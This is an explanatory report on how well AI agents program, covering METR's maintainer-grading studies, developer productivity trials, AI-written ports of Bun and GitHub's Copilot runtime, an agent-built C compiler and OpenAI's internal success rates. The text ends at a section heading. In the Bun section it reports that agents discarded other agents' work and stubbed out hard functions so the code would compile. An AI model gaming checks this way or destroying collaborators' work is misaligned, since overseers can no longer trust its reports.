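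Designing an evaluation usually involves programming, but the hard part is deciding beforehand what is worth measuring, how a model could score well without having the skill, and which tasks will still be informative when the results come in. Senior engineers make similar decisions when they choose what to build. Rating philosophical arguments is much less related to programming, and is better evidence about whether a model can recognise good reasoning when no program can check the answer.

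The models have improved at designing evaluations. METR rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier models were "clearly below" it. If no design was useful, then either the bar is set below usefulness, or a model can do respectably on most of what METR scores and still produce a design that its staff wouldn't use. Either way, the gap seems to be closing, although METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks of this kind to remain hard to establish.

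Training may explain why models are weaker at open-ended research than at coding. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. A program can easily check millions of answers to coding or mathematics problems, but it can't readily check whether a research direction was worth choosing, which may not be clear for years. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's more creative tests and was not surprised that models did poorly on open-ended ones.

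The same reasoning gives some reason to expect the gap between test results and human grades to persist in software, because good design is harder to reward automatically than correct behaviour. But code quality improved between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which suggests that training can improve design too.

### How far to trust the graders

As Timothy Lee notes, people may not agree on whether a real piece of work was done well. Having several people grade the same piece independently would show how much they disagree, but METR's study wasn't designed to do this. Where a project had two maintainers, METR divided the patches between them at random, and the other two projects had one maintainer each. The 68% acceptance rate for human patches is a rough substitute for such a measure. It reflects disagreement between reviewers, but also the absence of the discussion around each old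 patch and of the automatic checks a project normally runs on new code.

Some of that disagreement is over minor details. On average, the maintainers rated the human patches about 90% of the way to something they would accept, so METR tried a more forgiving measure that counted any patch rated above 80%. The adjusted scores were still about half what the tests indicated, so minor objections don't explain the result.

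Graders who know that a machine did the work may be harder on it, or more easily impressed. METR hid who had written each patch, but acknowledges that maintainers could have recognised AI from its habits and typical mistakes. It found that maintainers became neither stricter nor more lenient over the course of the study, although they saw several patches for the same issue.

Epoch's researchers were in a more awkward position because they were judging whether AI could do their own jobs, and they had written the tasks and set the standard themselves. This could have made them too strict without their meaning to be. But they gave up the chart-making task as soon as a model could do it, which suggests they weren't trying to protect their jobs.

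Eleven tasks from one employer are also a narrow basis for conclusions about work in general. A model that could meet the standard on 24% of such tasks would still fail all eleven about one time in twenty. Some of Epoch's requirements reflect its house style. Fable 5.1 lost marks for a crowded chart that didn't look like Epoch's other charts, but another organisation might have wanted the extra detail.

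The Remote Labor Index is much broader, with 240 projects from 358 freelancers. Human graders judged Claude Fable 5's work at least as good as the professional's on 16.1% of the projects it attempted. The best agent at the index's launch, less than eight months earlier, scored 2.5%. The index includes web applications and data analysis, but also architecture, animation and audio, so most of the failures are weak evidence about programming. Still, the results make it unlikely that Epoch's low marks merely reflected one group's tastes.

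All these graders judged whether the work was good enough to use, not whether it matched what the best programmers would have written. METR suggests a study that would come closer to a fair comparison, in which people and agents both take a patch through review and revision until it is finished, and researchers record how long each needs. If the people were leading engineers and the reviewers didn't know whose work they were reading, the study could compare AI with the best programmers on this kind of work, for which no ranking exists.

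## Controlled experiments on developers with and without AI

The models in METR's and Epoch's grading studies worked alone, but most programmers use AI as a tool for work they remain responsible for. Researchers have run experiments on whether it makes them faster. In early 2025, METR found that experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. Its follow-up suggests a speedup, but by then so many developers disliked working without AI that METR considers the new result unreliable.

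### What random assignment adds

Comparing developers who use AI with developers who don't can be misleading. Keen users may already have been more productive, or may use AI mainly for jobs that would have been quick anyway. In a randomised controlled trial, chance decides which people or tasks get the AI, so any other differences between the two groups are due to luck. The trial estimates how much AI changes the participants' work, but it doesn't compare them with an AI working alone.

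METR's trials measure the percentage change in working time:

S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time with AI disallowed) − 1

If S is −20%, an hour's task takes 48 minutes with AI. If S is +20%, it takes 72.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, explain why METR wanted a new kind of trial. An earlier experiment found programmers 56% faster with AI, but they were writing a very basic web server, and models had probably seen many of those in training. Other studies counted lines of code or pull requests at real companies. Those counts can rise without productivity rising if AI writes longer code or people split the same work into smaller pieces.

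### The slowdown of early 2025

METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. On average they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code each. METR paid them $150 an hour.

The developers listed real bugs and features they wanted to work on, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The recorded time included any changes reviewers asked for, and the projects had strict standards, so submitting sloppy work would have saved little time.

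The developers completed 246 tasks and took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw averages differ by 34%, but Becker and colleagues adjusted for difficulty because the developers' own predictions suggested that the AI tasks happened to be slightly harder.

Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they still believed AI had reduced their time by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% reduction and machine learning experts 38%. The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longer, so their mistake was mainly in judging AI's effect. Nate Rush of METR told Davison, in *Does AI really make coding faster?*, that the study doesn't fully explain why the developers' beliefs differed from the measured times.

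### Why the experts were slower

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and identified five as likely. One was over-optimism about AI, because developers who noticed that it was slowing them down could have stopped using it.

Another is that the developers knew their projects well. They slowed down more on familiar kinds of task and on tasks they could complete from memory. AI was more useful when they had to learn something, such as an unfamiliar testing method. They also relied on knowledge that nobody had written down. One explained that a particular line of code had to stay because of an odd case of compatibility with older versions, which the model had no information about.

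The size and complexity of the projects made the work harder for the AI, which sometimes changed unrelated code. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to its code. In the screen recordings, reviewing and cleaning up its output took about 9% of their time on AI tasks.

The evidence for ten other possible causes was mixed or missing. Developers wrote 47% more code per predicted hour when they could use AI, which might mean that they did more than the task required. But those who said their tasks had grown beyond the original requirements slowed down less than the others. Some developers said they had used AI too much because they were in an experiment, but those who used it as they normally would slowed down by a similar amount.

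Becker and colleagues found evidence against the remaining six. For example, most developers used similar editors with and without AI, and they still took 24% longer with AI. Cheating was rare, with three cases in 54 recordings. All of this is suggestive at best, because 246 tasks are too few to divide reliably into so many subgroups.

The slowdown suggested that, in early 2025, experts still had knowledge of their own projects that the tools lacked. It didn't show that AI slowed programmers in general. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large speedups on new projects or unfamiliar code. They also had preliminary evidence that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, could often get the core of a task right in several of these projects, but the agents typically left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules.

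### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. In it, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, the estimate is 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

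Neither result rules out the possibility that AI had no effect on developers' speed. The change among the returning developers is large, but their interval still overlaps slightly with that of the first trial, and six of the original 16 developers are not among them. The numbers alone therefore suggest, but do not establish, a shift from slowdown to speedup.

Selection bias makes the true speedup harder to estimate, because the developers and tasks in the study differed systematically from those left out. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Participants could choose which tasks to submit, and 30% to 50% said they had held some back to avoid doing them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

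If a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for four of them but doesn't change the other six, a trial of all ten would find an average saving of 20%. If the developer leaves two of those four out of the trial, the measured saving falls to 12.5%. It also falls if the developers most enthusiastic about AI don't take part. METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate the speedup.

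It is harder to tell whether other problems make the estimated speedup too high or too low. Some developers often left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them. If the abandoned tasks were the slowest, the average time without AI is too low, which again hides a speedup. Developers who worked on something else while an agent was running found it hard to say how long the first task had taken. Some also said that they chose different work when using agents, favoring tasks that AI does well, so the time saved may be worth less than it appears.

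METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably deterred more people. But selection had already affected the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant says they held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The original 19% may therefore overstate how much AI slowed these developers across all their work.

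*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) examines how much selection could matter by reanalysing the data with assumptions chosen to favour a high speedup. This gives a speedup of about 20%, compared with the 6% measured for the whole sample. The author doesn't offer 20% as a best guess, but it shows that a substantial correction for selection need not produce a very large speedup.

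Developers' own estimates are much higher. In a survey published in May 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, which would mean a 67% cut in time. Respondents said the value of their work had increased less, by a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the developers in the first trial had been. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026), a review of research on coding assistants, found that results were more often positive when they rested on opinions than when they rested on objective measures or statistical tests.

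METR is considering running shorter, better-paid experiments or setting the tasks itself. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. That would make it harder for developers to choose tasks to suit the study, but would discourage even more of those who dislike working without AI from taking part.

### More code, more review

Natural experiments use differences in when people or companies adopt AI to estimate what would have happened without it, so nobody has to be asked to give it up. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied engineers at Microsoft who started using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in January 2026. They used the records of engineers who never adopted either tool to predict how many pull requests the adopters would have merged without them. The adopters merged 24% more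 than predicted (interval 14.5% to 33.7%), and the gain didn't clearly fade over four months.

As a check, Murphy-Hill and colleagues repeated the calculation with a false starting date in October 2025 and found no effect. That makes it less likely that the adopters were already pulling ahead, but the engineers still chose whether to adopt. Microsoft employs all three researchers, owns GitHub and sells AI tools.

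*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured both how much code developers wrote with AI and how much software they released. It matched more than 100,000 developers who adopted AI with similar developers from a year earlier. With the whole range of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, developers made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes to the code) but published only 30% more releases (versions of a program meant for users). Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work that remains after the code is written, such as reviewing it and deciding when to release it.

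*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found a similar pattern across 718 companies that adopted AI at different times. Agents raised pull requests by 23%, but the number of completed pieces of work didn't rise significantly, and the data rule out a gain of more than 12%. Microsoft's 24% therefore can't be taken as a 24% increase in useful software.

Extra time in review offset some of the gain. In the Chen and Stratton data, as reported in Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026), the average time from submitting a pull request to merging it grew by 49% after companies adopted agents. The share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for corrections nearly doubled. The code may have been worse, but reviewers may also have become more suspicious of code they knew an agent had written.

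There is less experimental evidence on code quality. *Echoes of AI* (2025) presents the first randomised trial of maintainability, or how easily developers can change the code later. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) cites a controlled experiment on maintainability that found no penalty when later developers built on code written with AI. That is reassuring about code written by a person with an assistant, but it is weaker evidence about code from agents that produce whole pull requests by themselves.

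Using AI can also leave programmers with a poorer understanding of their code. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) randomly assigned 52 developers to learn an unfamiliar Python library with or without AI help. Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows* reports that those with AI scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, against 67% for the others. The AI group finished the task about two minutes sooner, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. People who asked the AI for explanations did much better on the quiz than those who had it do everything. The quiz came straight after about an hour of learning, so it can't show how years of using AI affect a programmer.

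### Senior and junior developers

Studies differ on which developers gain most from AI. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines randomised trials of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers who got an AI assistant that suggested code as they typed completed 26% more tasks. The standard error was 10.3 points, so the plausible range is about 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers used the assistant more and gained more from it.

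Simone Daniotti and colleagues used software to recognise AI-written code in the work of 160,000 GitHub developers from 2019 to 2024. They estimated that AI raised output by 3.6%, with almost all of the gain going to developers with at least six years of activity, Hindustan Times' *Scientifically Speaking* reports. Early-career developers used AI more but showed no measurable gain. In a commentary on the study, Lingfei Wu and Bogdan Vasilescu argue that programmers need a certain level of expertise to notice when AI code looks right but will fail in a complex system.

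The company trials are better evidence of cause and effect because they assigned the assistant at random. But they counted completed tasks, and a junior developer could complete more tasks while creating extra work for a senior reviewer. The tools were also much weaker than current agents. At Microsoft in 2026, Murphy-Hill and colleagues found larger gains among the newest and the longest-serving engineers than among those in between. They are cautious about the gains among the newest engineers, who would probably have merged more pull requests anyway as they settled in.

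None of these studies looks at the world's best programmers separately. METR's first trial came closest to testing people with exceptional knowledge of their own code, but it had only 16 participants.

### What a speedup cannot reveal

A trial can record the same time saving for a weak AI and a much stronger one. Suppose a task takes an expert two hours alone and 96 minutes with an AI, a saving of 20%. A fairly weak AI could save those 24 minutes by writing the tests and documentation while the expert does everything difficult. A much stronger AI could save the same amount by finishing the whole task correctly in six minutes, if the expert then spends 90 minutes checking it.

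The 2025 slowdown is informative mainly because METR also recorded how often the developers rejected or rewrote the AI's output, and what knowledge they had that the AI lacked. The 2026 estimates are evidence that the tools have become more useful, but they can't show whether the tools now program better than the people using them.

A trial could separate these cases by also having the AI do the tasks alone. Bennett and colleagues (2026) registered such a design in August 2026, in *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*. They randomly assigned 6,806 employees of an IT company based in India to work with no AI, a weaker AI or a stronger one. Staff who don't normally write code always got one of the two AIs. Participants add features to an internal program whose code has never been online, and hidden tests score the results. The same models also attempt every task alone.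 If they score as well alone as with a person, the person adds little that the tests can measure.

Bennett and colleagues have not yet published results. Their design favours the humans in one respect, because they removed every task that the strongest model solved on its first attempt. The "experts" are staff on the company's leadership and technical track, and were not chosen for being among the best programmers in the world.

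## Large software projects written mostly by AI

METR's trials used tasks that take hours, but AI agents have also written whole programs of 100,000 lines or more, and people now use some of them every day. Most of what is known about these projects comes from the engineers who ran them. Each account describes how one job went, with no second team doing the same job for comparison. In the most detailed account, one engineer supervised up to 64 agents that translated more than half a million lines of code in 11 days.

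### Bun: everything at once

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the port of Bun, a tool that runs and packages JavaScript programs and is downloaded more than 22 million times a month. Jarred Sumner had built Bun in Zig, a language in which programmers release memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes and memory leaks. The Rust compiler rejects many such mistakes, but Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code would need about a year to rewrite it in Rust. In May 2026 he tried the rewrite with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

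1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with the model how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and the model turned the discussion into a written guide. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory.
2. One agent translated a file, two others looked for reasons why the translation was wrong, and a fourth applied the corrections. Sumner tried this on three files before starting on all 1,448.
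3. None of the translated code worked at first. The compiler found about 16,000 errors, which the harness divided among the agents.
4. The agents ran Bun's existing tests and repaired whatever failed. The tests are written in TypeScript, so they worked on the Rust version too. On Linux they made nearly 1.4 million checks.

Sumner watched the agents for most of the 11 days. When something went wrong, he usually changed their instructions instead of correcting the code himself. Early on, some agents ran commands that hid or discarded other agents' work. Later, agents got code to compile by replacing difficult functions with empty stand-ins. Before accepting the port, Sumner compared much of the new code with the old and confirmed that the tests were really running. The computing would have cost an outside customer about $165,000, though the cost to Anthropic, which owns Bun, was probably different.

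By July, Sumner's team had fixed all 19 faults that it knew the port had introduced. Several came from code that looks the same in both languages but works differently. For example, Zig always runs the code inside an `assert` check, while Rust removes a `debug_assert!` check, and any code inside it, from the version that users get. One of these checks contained a step that Bun needed to reload files during development, so reloading worked in the programmers' test builds but sometimes failed for users. Elsewhere, an agent had left a temporary value of 64 where the Zig code used 2,048. This lowered the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, a limit that real projects reached. The tests had missed both faults.

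The new version also performed better. When Sumner's team packaged the same small project 2,000 times in one process, memory use reached 609 MB, compared with 6,745 MB for the old version. Web servers and other common jobs ran 2% to 5% faster. Much of the improvement came from Rust itself and from work done after the port, so it is weak evidence of how well the agents program. Anthropic has shipped the Rust version inside Claude Code since June, and Willison found signs of it in his own copy.

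According to Sumner, Bun's team finds the new code very similar to the old because the agents translated it so literally. The similarity should make the code easier to maintain, but it also limits the benefits of Rust. About 4% of the code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where programmers have to guarantee memory safety themselves.

### GitHub: one piece at a time

*Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) describes how Stephen Toub's team ported the harness behind GitHub's Copilot agent from TypeScript to Rust, producing about 800,000 lines of Rust code. The team moved it in stages, running old and new code together, while GitHub kept releasing new versions. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the port took 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests.

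GitHub advertised this port as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. Jovanović (2026) considers that true only in a narrow sense in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*. Toub led the port and agents wrote most of the code, with tokens costing about $120,000, but colleagues reviewed the work and built the parts that let other programs use the runtime.

No person read all of the Rust code, as Jovanović also points out. If all 800,000 lines went through the 128 pull requests, each added 6,250 lines on average, compared with about 17 for the human patches in METR's study of maintainers. At 400 lines an hour, for example, reading it all once would take 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work. GitHub therefore had to rely heavily on automated tests.

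In GitHub's own benchmarks, the new harness was 3 to 6 times as fast as the old one when run as a separate program. It was 6 to 21 times as fast when run inside the program using it, an option users still had to turn on in October. Rust is generally much faster than TypeScript, so a port written by people would probably have been much faster too.

Other teams have made similar moves. Microsoft ported the software that runs Copilot Cowork from Python to Rust while customers were using it (Jaloza, 2026, *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork*).

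### A C compiler from an empty folder

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes how he had 16 agents write a compiler from scratch in early 2026. The compiler translates programs from the language C into instructions for a processor. The agents used Claude Opus 4.6 and had no internet access. After two weeks and just under $20,000 of computing, they had written 100,000 lines of Rust that could compile the core of the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor. The compiler passed 99% of the tests in most of the standard suites.

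Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the harness, and let the agents choose their own tasks. This worked well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests, because each agent could take a different one. Compiling Linux, however, was a single enormous test, so all 16 agents ran into the same fault, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes.

Carlini's harness compiled most of Linux with GCC, an established C compiler, and a random selection of files with the new compiler. If the result failed to run, the fault had to involve the selected files, and the harness could narrow the search by compiling some of them with GCC instead. This let each agent work on a different fault.

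The compiler still had serious weaknesses. Even with every optimisation switched on, it produced less efficient programs than GCC does with every optimisation off. Starting Linux on ordinary PC processors requires some code that fits into 32 kilobytes, but the compiler's output for that code took more than 60, so GCC is used for that part instead. Carlini tried hard to fix several such weaknesses, but new features and bug fixes kept breaking what already worked.

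Carlini thought the Rust code was reasonable but nowhere near what an expert would write. Willison quotes a review by Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler tools LLVM and Clang. Lattner was generally impressed, and compared the result to a competent textbook compiler that a strong undergraduate team might build. Leading experts have rarely reviewed large AI-written programs, and this review puts the agents well below the best human programmers at design.

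That judgement applies to a model from February 2026. Opus 4.5, released less than three months earlier, had produced a compiler that could not handle any large real project, so models were improving quickly. However, the source code of several C compilers is public and was very probably in the training data, which makes writing one from scratch easier for a model than building something that nobody has built before.

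### What the proofs for 123 libraries guarantee

Tests missed the faults in Bun because they covered only some of the ways to use it. In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a software verification company, announced work that avoids this limitation for certain kinds of fault. Claude wrote mathematical proofs about 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use.

The work started from fuzz tests that people had already written, small programs that call a library with huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. According to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Ukrainian news report, Claude turned such tests for 239 entry points into formal specifications, exact mathematical statements of what must be true. It then wrote the proofs, and a separate program called Rocq checked them. Where Claude found a bug, it repaired the code and proved the repaired version.

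A typical statement to prove is that program P never causes a memory error on any input of at most N bytes. There are 256^1000, or about 10^2408, possible inputs of 1,000 bytes. The fuzz tests that Bun's team now runs had tried about 10^11 inputs by July. A proof covers every input up to the limit. Claude found a bug in an image decoder that appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory, conditions that random testing is unlikely to reach.

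The guarantee is strong but narrow. A decoder that returned a black picture for every file would never cause a memory error, so it could satisfy the statement above. The proofs also cover only programs that do one thing at a time, on RISC-V processors, in a simplified model of Linux. They apply to the compiled instructions, so a faulty compiler can't undermine them. But compiling the same library for an Intel laptop produces different instructions, which the proofs don't strictly cover.

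Anthropic contrasted this work with seL4, a small operating-system core whose verification took 20 person-years. The comparison is loose because the seL4 team proved much more. It proved that the system meets a detailed specification, including giving the right results, and had to develop many of its methods along the way. But Claude's job was harder in one respect, because the seL4 team designed its software with the proof in mind, while Claude had to work with libraries that mostly weren't written that way.

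People also wrote a proof by hand for CompCert, a C compiler. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* puts the effort at about three person-years. The proof establishes that compiled programs behave as their source code requires, whereas Carlini had only tests as evidence of this for the agents' compiler. A closer comparison between Claude and the human teams would give Claude one of the teams' specifications, without the published proof, and record how long it took.

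### Lines per day and dollars per line

Dividing the reported sizes by the reported times and costs gives some striking figures.

| Project | Lines | Time | Lines per day | Computing cost | Cost per line | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun port | 535,496 | 11 days | 48,700 | $165,000 | 31 cents | Sumner |
| GitHub port | 800,000 | 14.5 weeks | 7,900 | $120,000 | 15 cents | Jovanović |
| C compiler | 100,000 | 2 weeks | 7,100 | $20,000 | 20 cents | Carlini |

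The rows for Bun and GitHub's port count different code, so Bun's cost per line, which is twice as high, is not directly comparable. Bun's 535,496 lines are the Zig code that the agents translated, excluding comments, while GitHub's 800,000 are the resulting Rust code. By July, Bun's Rust code had about 780,000 lines, which would make the cost 21 cents a line. The change that Sumner merged added 1,009,272 lines, which would make it 16 cents.

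Counting lines also favors wordy code. Carlini found that models often rewrite code that already exists elsewhere in the program, and he assigned one agent to merge the duplicates. Removing them improved the compiler but raised its cost per line.

The number of lines written per day can be a poor measure of how difficult or valuable the work is. Claude translated the 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. TechRadar's *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* reports that this took 11 days, the same as the Bun port. Claude wrote about 1.2 million lines a day, 24 times the rate of the Bun port, but most of that difference reflects how much detail Lean needs.

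The costs in the table also leave out people's time and the years of work spent on the existing tests. If an engineer costs $200,000 a year, Sumner's estimate of three engineers for a year comes to $600,000, more than three times the computing bill for Bun, though this comparison depends on an estimate nobody can check.

*Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* criticises a Microsoft job advertisement's goal of having one engineer convert a million lines of code in one month. The essay calls it dangerously naive to think that a few engineers with AI could modernise a system of several million lines in months. The Bun port was faster than Microsoft's goal, so the rate is possible. But the engineer in charge had created Bun, and its tests were unusually thorough, whereas a bank's 30-year-old payment system may have poor tests and no original programmers left to ask.

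### How the agents could tell when they were right

In all of these projects, the agents could check their work against something that already existed. Bun's agents had the Zig code and its tests, and Willison (2026) credits the test suite with making the port possible. Carlini's agents had standard test suites and GCC. For the 123 libraries, the fuzz tests determined what to prove, and Rocq rejected any faulty proof.

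Julien Danjou's *I Shipped a Rust Binary. I Can't Write Rust* explains why a port is much safer than a fresh start. Old code contains years of fixes for odd cases that customers discovered. A team that starts again loses those fixes, while a port keeps the old behaviour and tests. Danjou's company, Mergify, ported its command-line tool from Python to Rust in more than forty pull requests, although he can't write Rust.

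Sometimes a program can derive the specification from the old code. In an earlier project, Theorem used AI to translate mathematical statements from Rocq into Lean. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a generator that produced the exact condition a correct translation of each statement had to meet. People had to define the generator only once. The AI then translated 97% of the statements without help, and people dealt with the six hardest.

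Carlini's project provides the best evidence that such feedback matters, because the agents made no further progress on Linux until they could use GCC to find which files were causing the problem. But missing feedback doesn't explain every weakness. The speed of compiled programs is easy to measure, and one agent was assigned to improve it, yet the programs still ran slowly.

At least one large project began without an existing program to copy. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes software that grew to about a million lines in five months, starting with no human-written code. Three engineers directed the agents, which produced roughly 1,500 pull requests. A ready-made specification is therefore not necessary, but in this project people had to direct the work as it went on. The pace was about 6,600 lines a day, much slower than Bun's. OpenAI's agents started with GPT-5, a much older model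 than Fable 5, so the difference can't be attributed to the missing specification alone.

Most of the recorded failures were early attempts at something that later worked, such as Opus 4.5's compiler. Anthropic also needed several attempts to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, even though Lean could check every step. An exact specification helps an agent recognise wrong answers but doesn't guarantee that it will find a correct one.

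### What the case reports leave out

No human team did any of these jobs in parallel for comparison. Sumner, who estimated that the port would have taken three engineers a year, knows Bun better than anybody, but he is also an Anthropic employee looking back on a success. METR's first trial showed that developers can be very wrong about how much time AI saves them. Sumner also says the realistic alternative was no rewrite, so the port did not save three years of engineers' time.

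Successful projects are also much more likely to become public than failed ones. Sumner did not expect the port to work and had planned to spend a week finding out. If it had failed, he would have been much less likely to write a long article about it. Suppose 20 teams attempt a port and each has a 25% chance of success. On average five succeed, and if only those five publish, readers see five successes and no failures.

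All three large coding projects in the table come from companies that sell the AI involved. Their engineers were fairly open about problems. Carlini listed the compiler's faults and published its code, which allowed Lattner to review it, and Sumner explained several of the port's mistakes line by line. Readers can check much of this, but not how many similar projects the same companies dropped.

The people in charge were also exceptional. Sumner wrote the first version of Bun alone in a year, and Carlini used to test the security of large companies' products for a living by breaking into them. Nobody could translate 48,700 lines a day by hand, so agents are far faster than the best programmers at this kind of work. But Sumner decided the port was worth doing, chose to replace everything at once and noticed when the agents were cheating. The reports can't show how well the same agents would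 have done under an average engineer.

Maintenance problems may also take years to appear. As of December 2026, the Bun port is less than seven months old, and its maintainers still remember the Zig version.

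## Success rates on everyday work inside AI companies

Engineers rarely write about large projects that failed, but OpenAI has published success rates for the everyday work its researchers give to coding agents, in two posts from September and November 2026, both called *Research acceleration*. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents finished 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. That is rapid progress, but based on METR's time horizons, one would expect them to succeed on more than 90% of tasks of that length.

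### How OpenAI judged success

OpenAI described its method in September. The tasks came from its whole research organisation, which includes people who build infrastructure or manage projects. An AI agent judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long they would take a person. It counted only tasks whose real outcome the agent could establish, and it dropped any point on the chart with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

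An AI judge can be too generous, as the Remote Labor Index showed, and leaving out unclear cases can distort the result in either direction. Suppose the classifier labels three-quarters of the tasks as successes or failures, and 46% of those are successes. The success rate for all tasks could then be anywhere from 35%, if every unclear task failed, to 60%, if every one succeeded.

The September figures also included tasks that succeeded only with human help. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention by a researcher. The November figures are for agents working alone, and their success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% in March to 35% in October.

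### Watching a training run and writing the code that serves a model

Success rates varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them. Their lowest rate was 25%, for writing code for the systems that run finished models for users. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), also reports 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments where models are trained and tested. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

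Of these types of work, work on the code that serves models is probably the closest to what top software engineers do, because that code has to be fast, work across many machines and keep running while people use it. The 25% success rate is therefore more relevant to a comparison with the best programmers than the 46%. But part of the difference between types may come from task length, if such tasks tend to take people longer than checking on a training run.

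OpenAI warns that part of the rise since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Between January and August, agent use grew especially for technical help and for monitoring runs, two of the things agents do best. If, for example, researchers delegated only monitoring and serving code, and monitoring grew from 30% to 60% of the tasks, average success would climb from 41% to 57% even if the agents had not improved. The real effect was probably smaller, because researchers also began to delegate higher-level work, which should lower the rate.

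Google DeepMind published a similar chart, covering a single period, when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam estimates that the company's agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks about nine minutes long. Google's safety report for the model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), concludes that AI has not significantly accelerated the company's research and development from end to end, though some components are becoming automated with people still involved.

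### A gap of ten to twenty times

METR estimated in May that Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, meaning it would succeed about half the time on tasks that take people that long. At METR's later rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would have reached about 40 hours, a working week, by October. Benjamin Todd, who founded the career-advice group 80,000 Hours, estimated 30 to 40 hours for the strongest available models from Anthropic's internal capability index. But OpenAI's agents already fail slightly more than half the time on tasks of two to four hours.

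Naam finds an even larger gap at 80% success. After allowing for unclear or impossible tasks and broken tools, Naam puts the time horizon of OpenAI's agents at 16 minutes. The horizons projected from benchmarks are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long as each company's horizon at work. Naam concludes that the famous charts badly misrepresent what AI can do at work, and that the gap is widening.

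The longer figure in this comparison is a projection based on a rule of thumb that every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index double the 80% horizon. METR also did not time people on the tasks at OpenAI or Google. Putting OpenAI's success rates into METR's formula, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two ranges, gives a rough check on the shorter figure.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
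|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's success rate at 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| OpenAI's success rate at 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is slower than METR's 3.6 months but still fast. The 80% horizon hardly moved, which supports Naam's point that reliability has lagged. The 80% estimate is the weaker of the two, though, because it projects from tasks of several hours down to tasks of minutes, where METR's formula fits worst.

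The gap is larger at 80% because success at OpenAI falls only slowly as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is 2.2 hours but the 80% horizon is only 16 minutes, so agents must also fail on many short tasks, and any good explanation of the gap has to account for those failures.

### Unclear requests and broken tools

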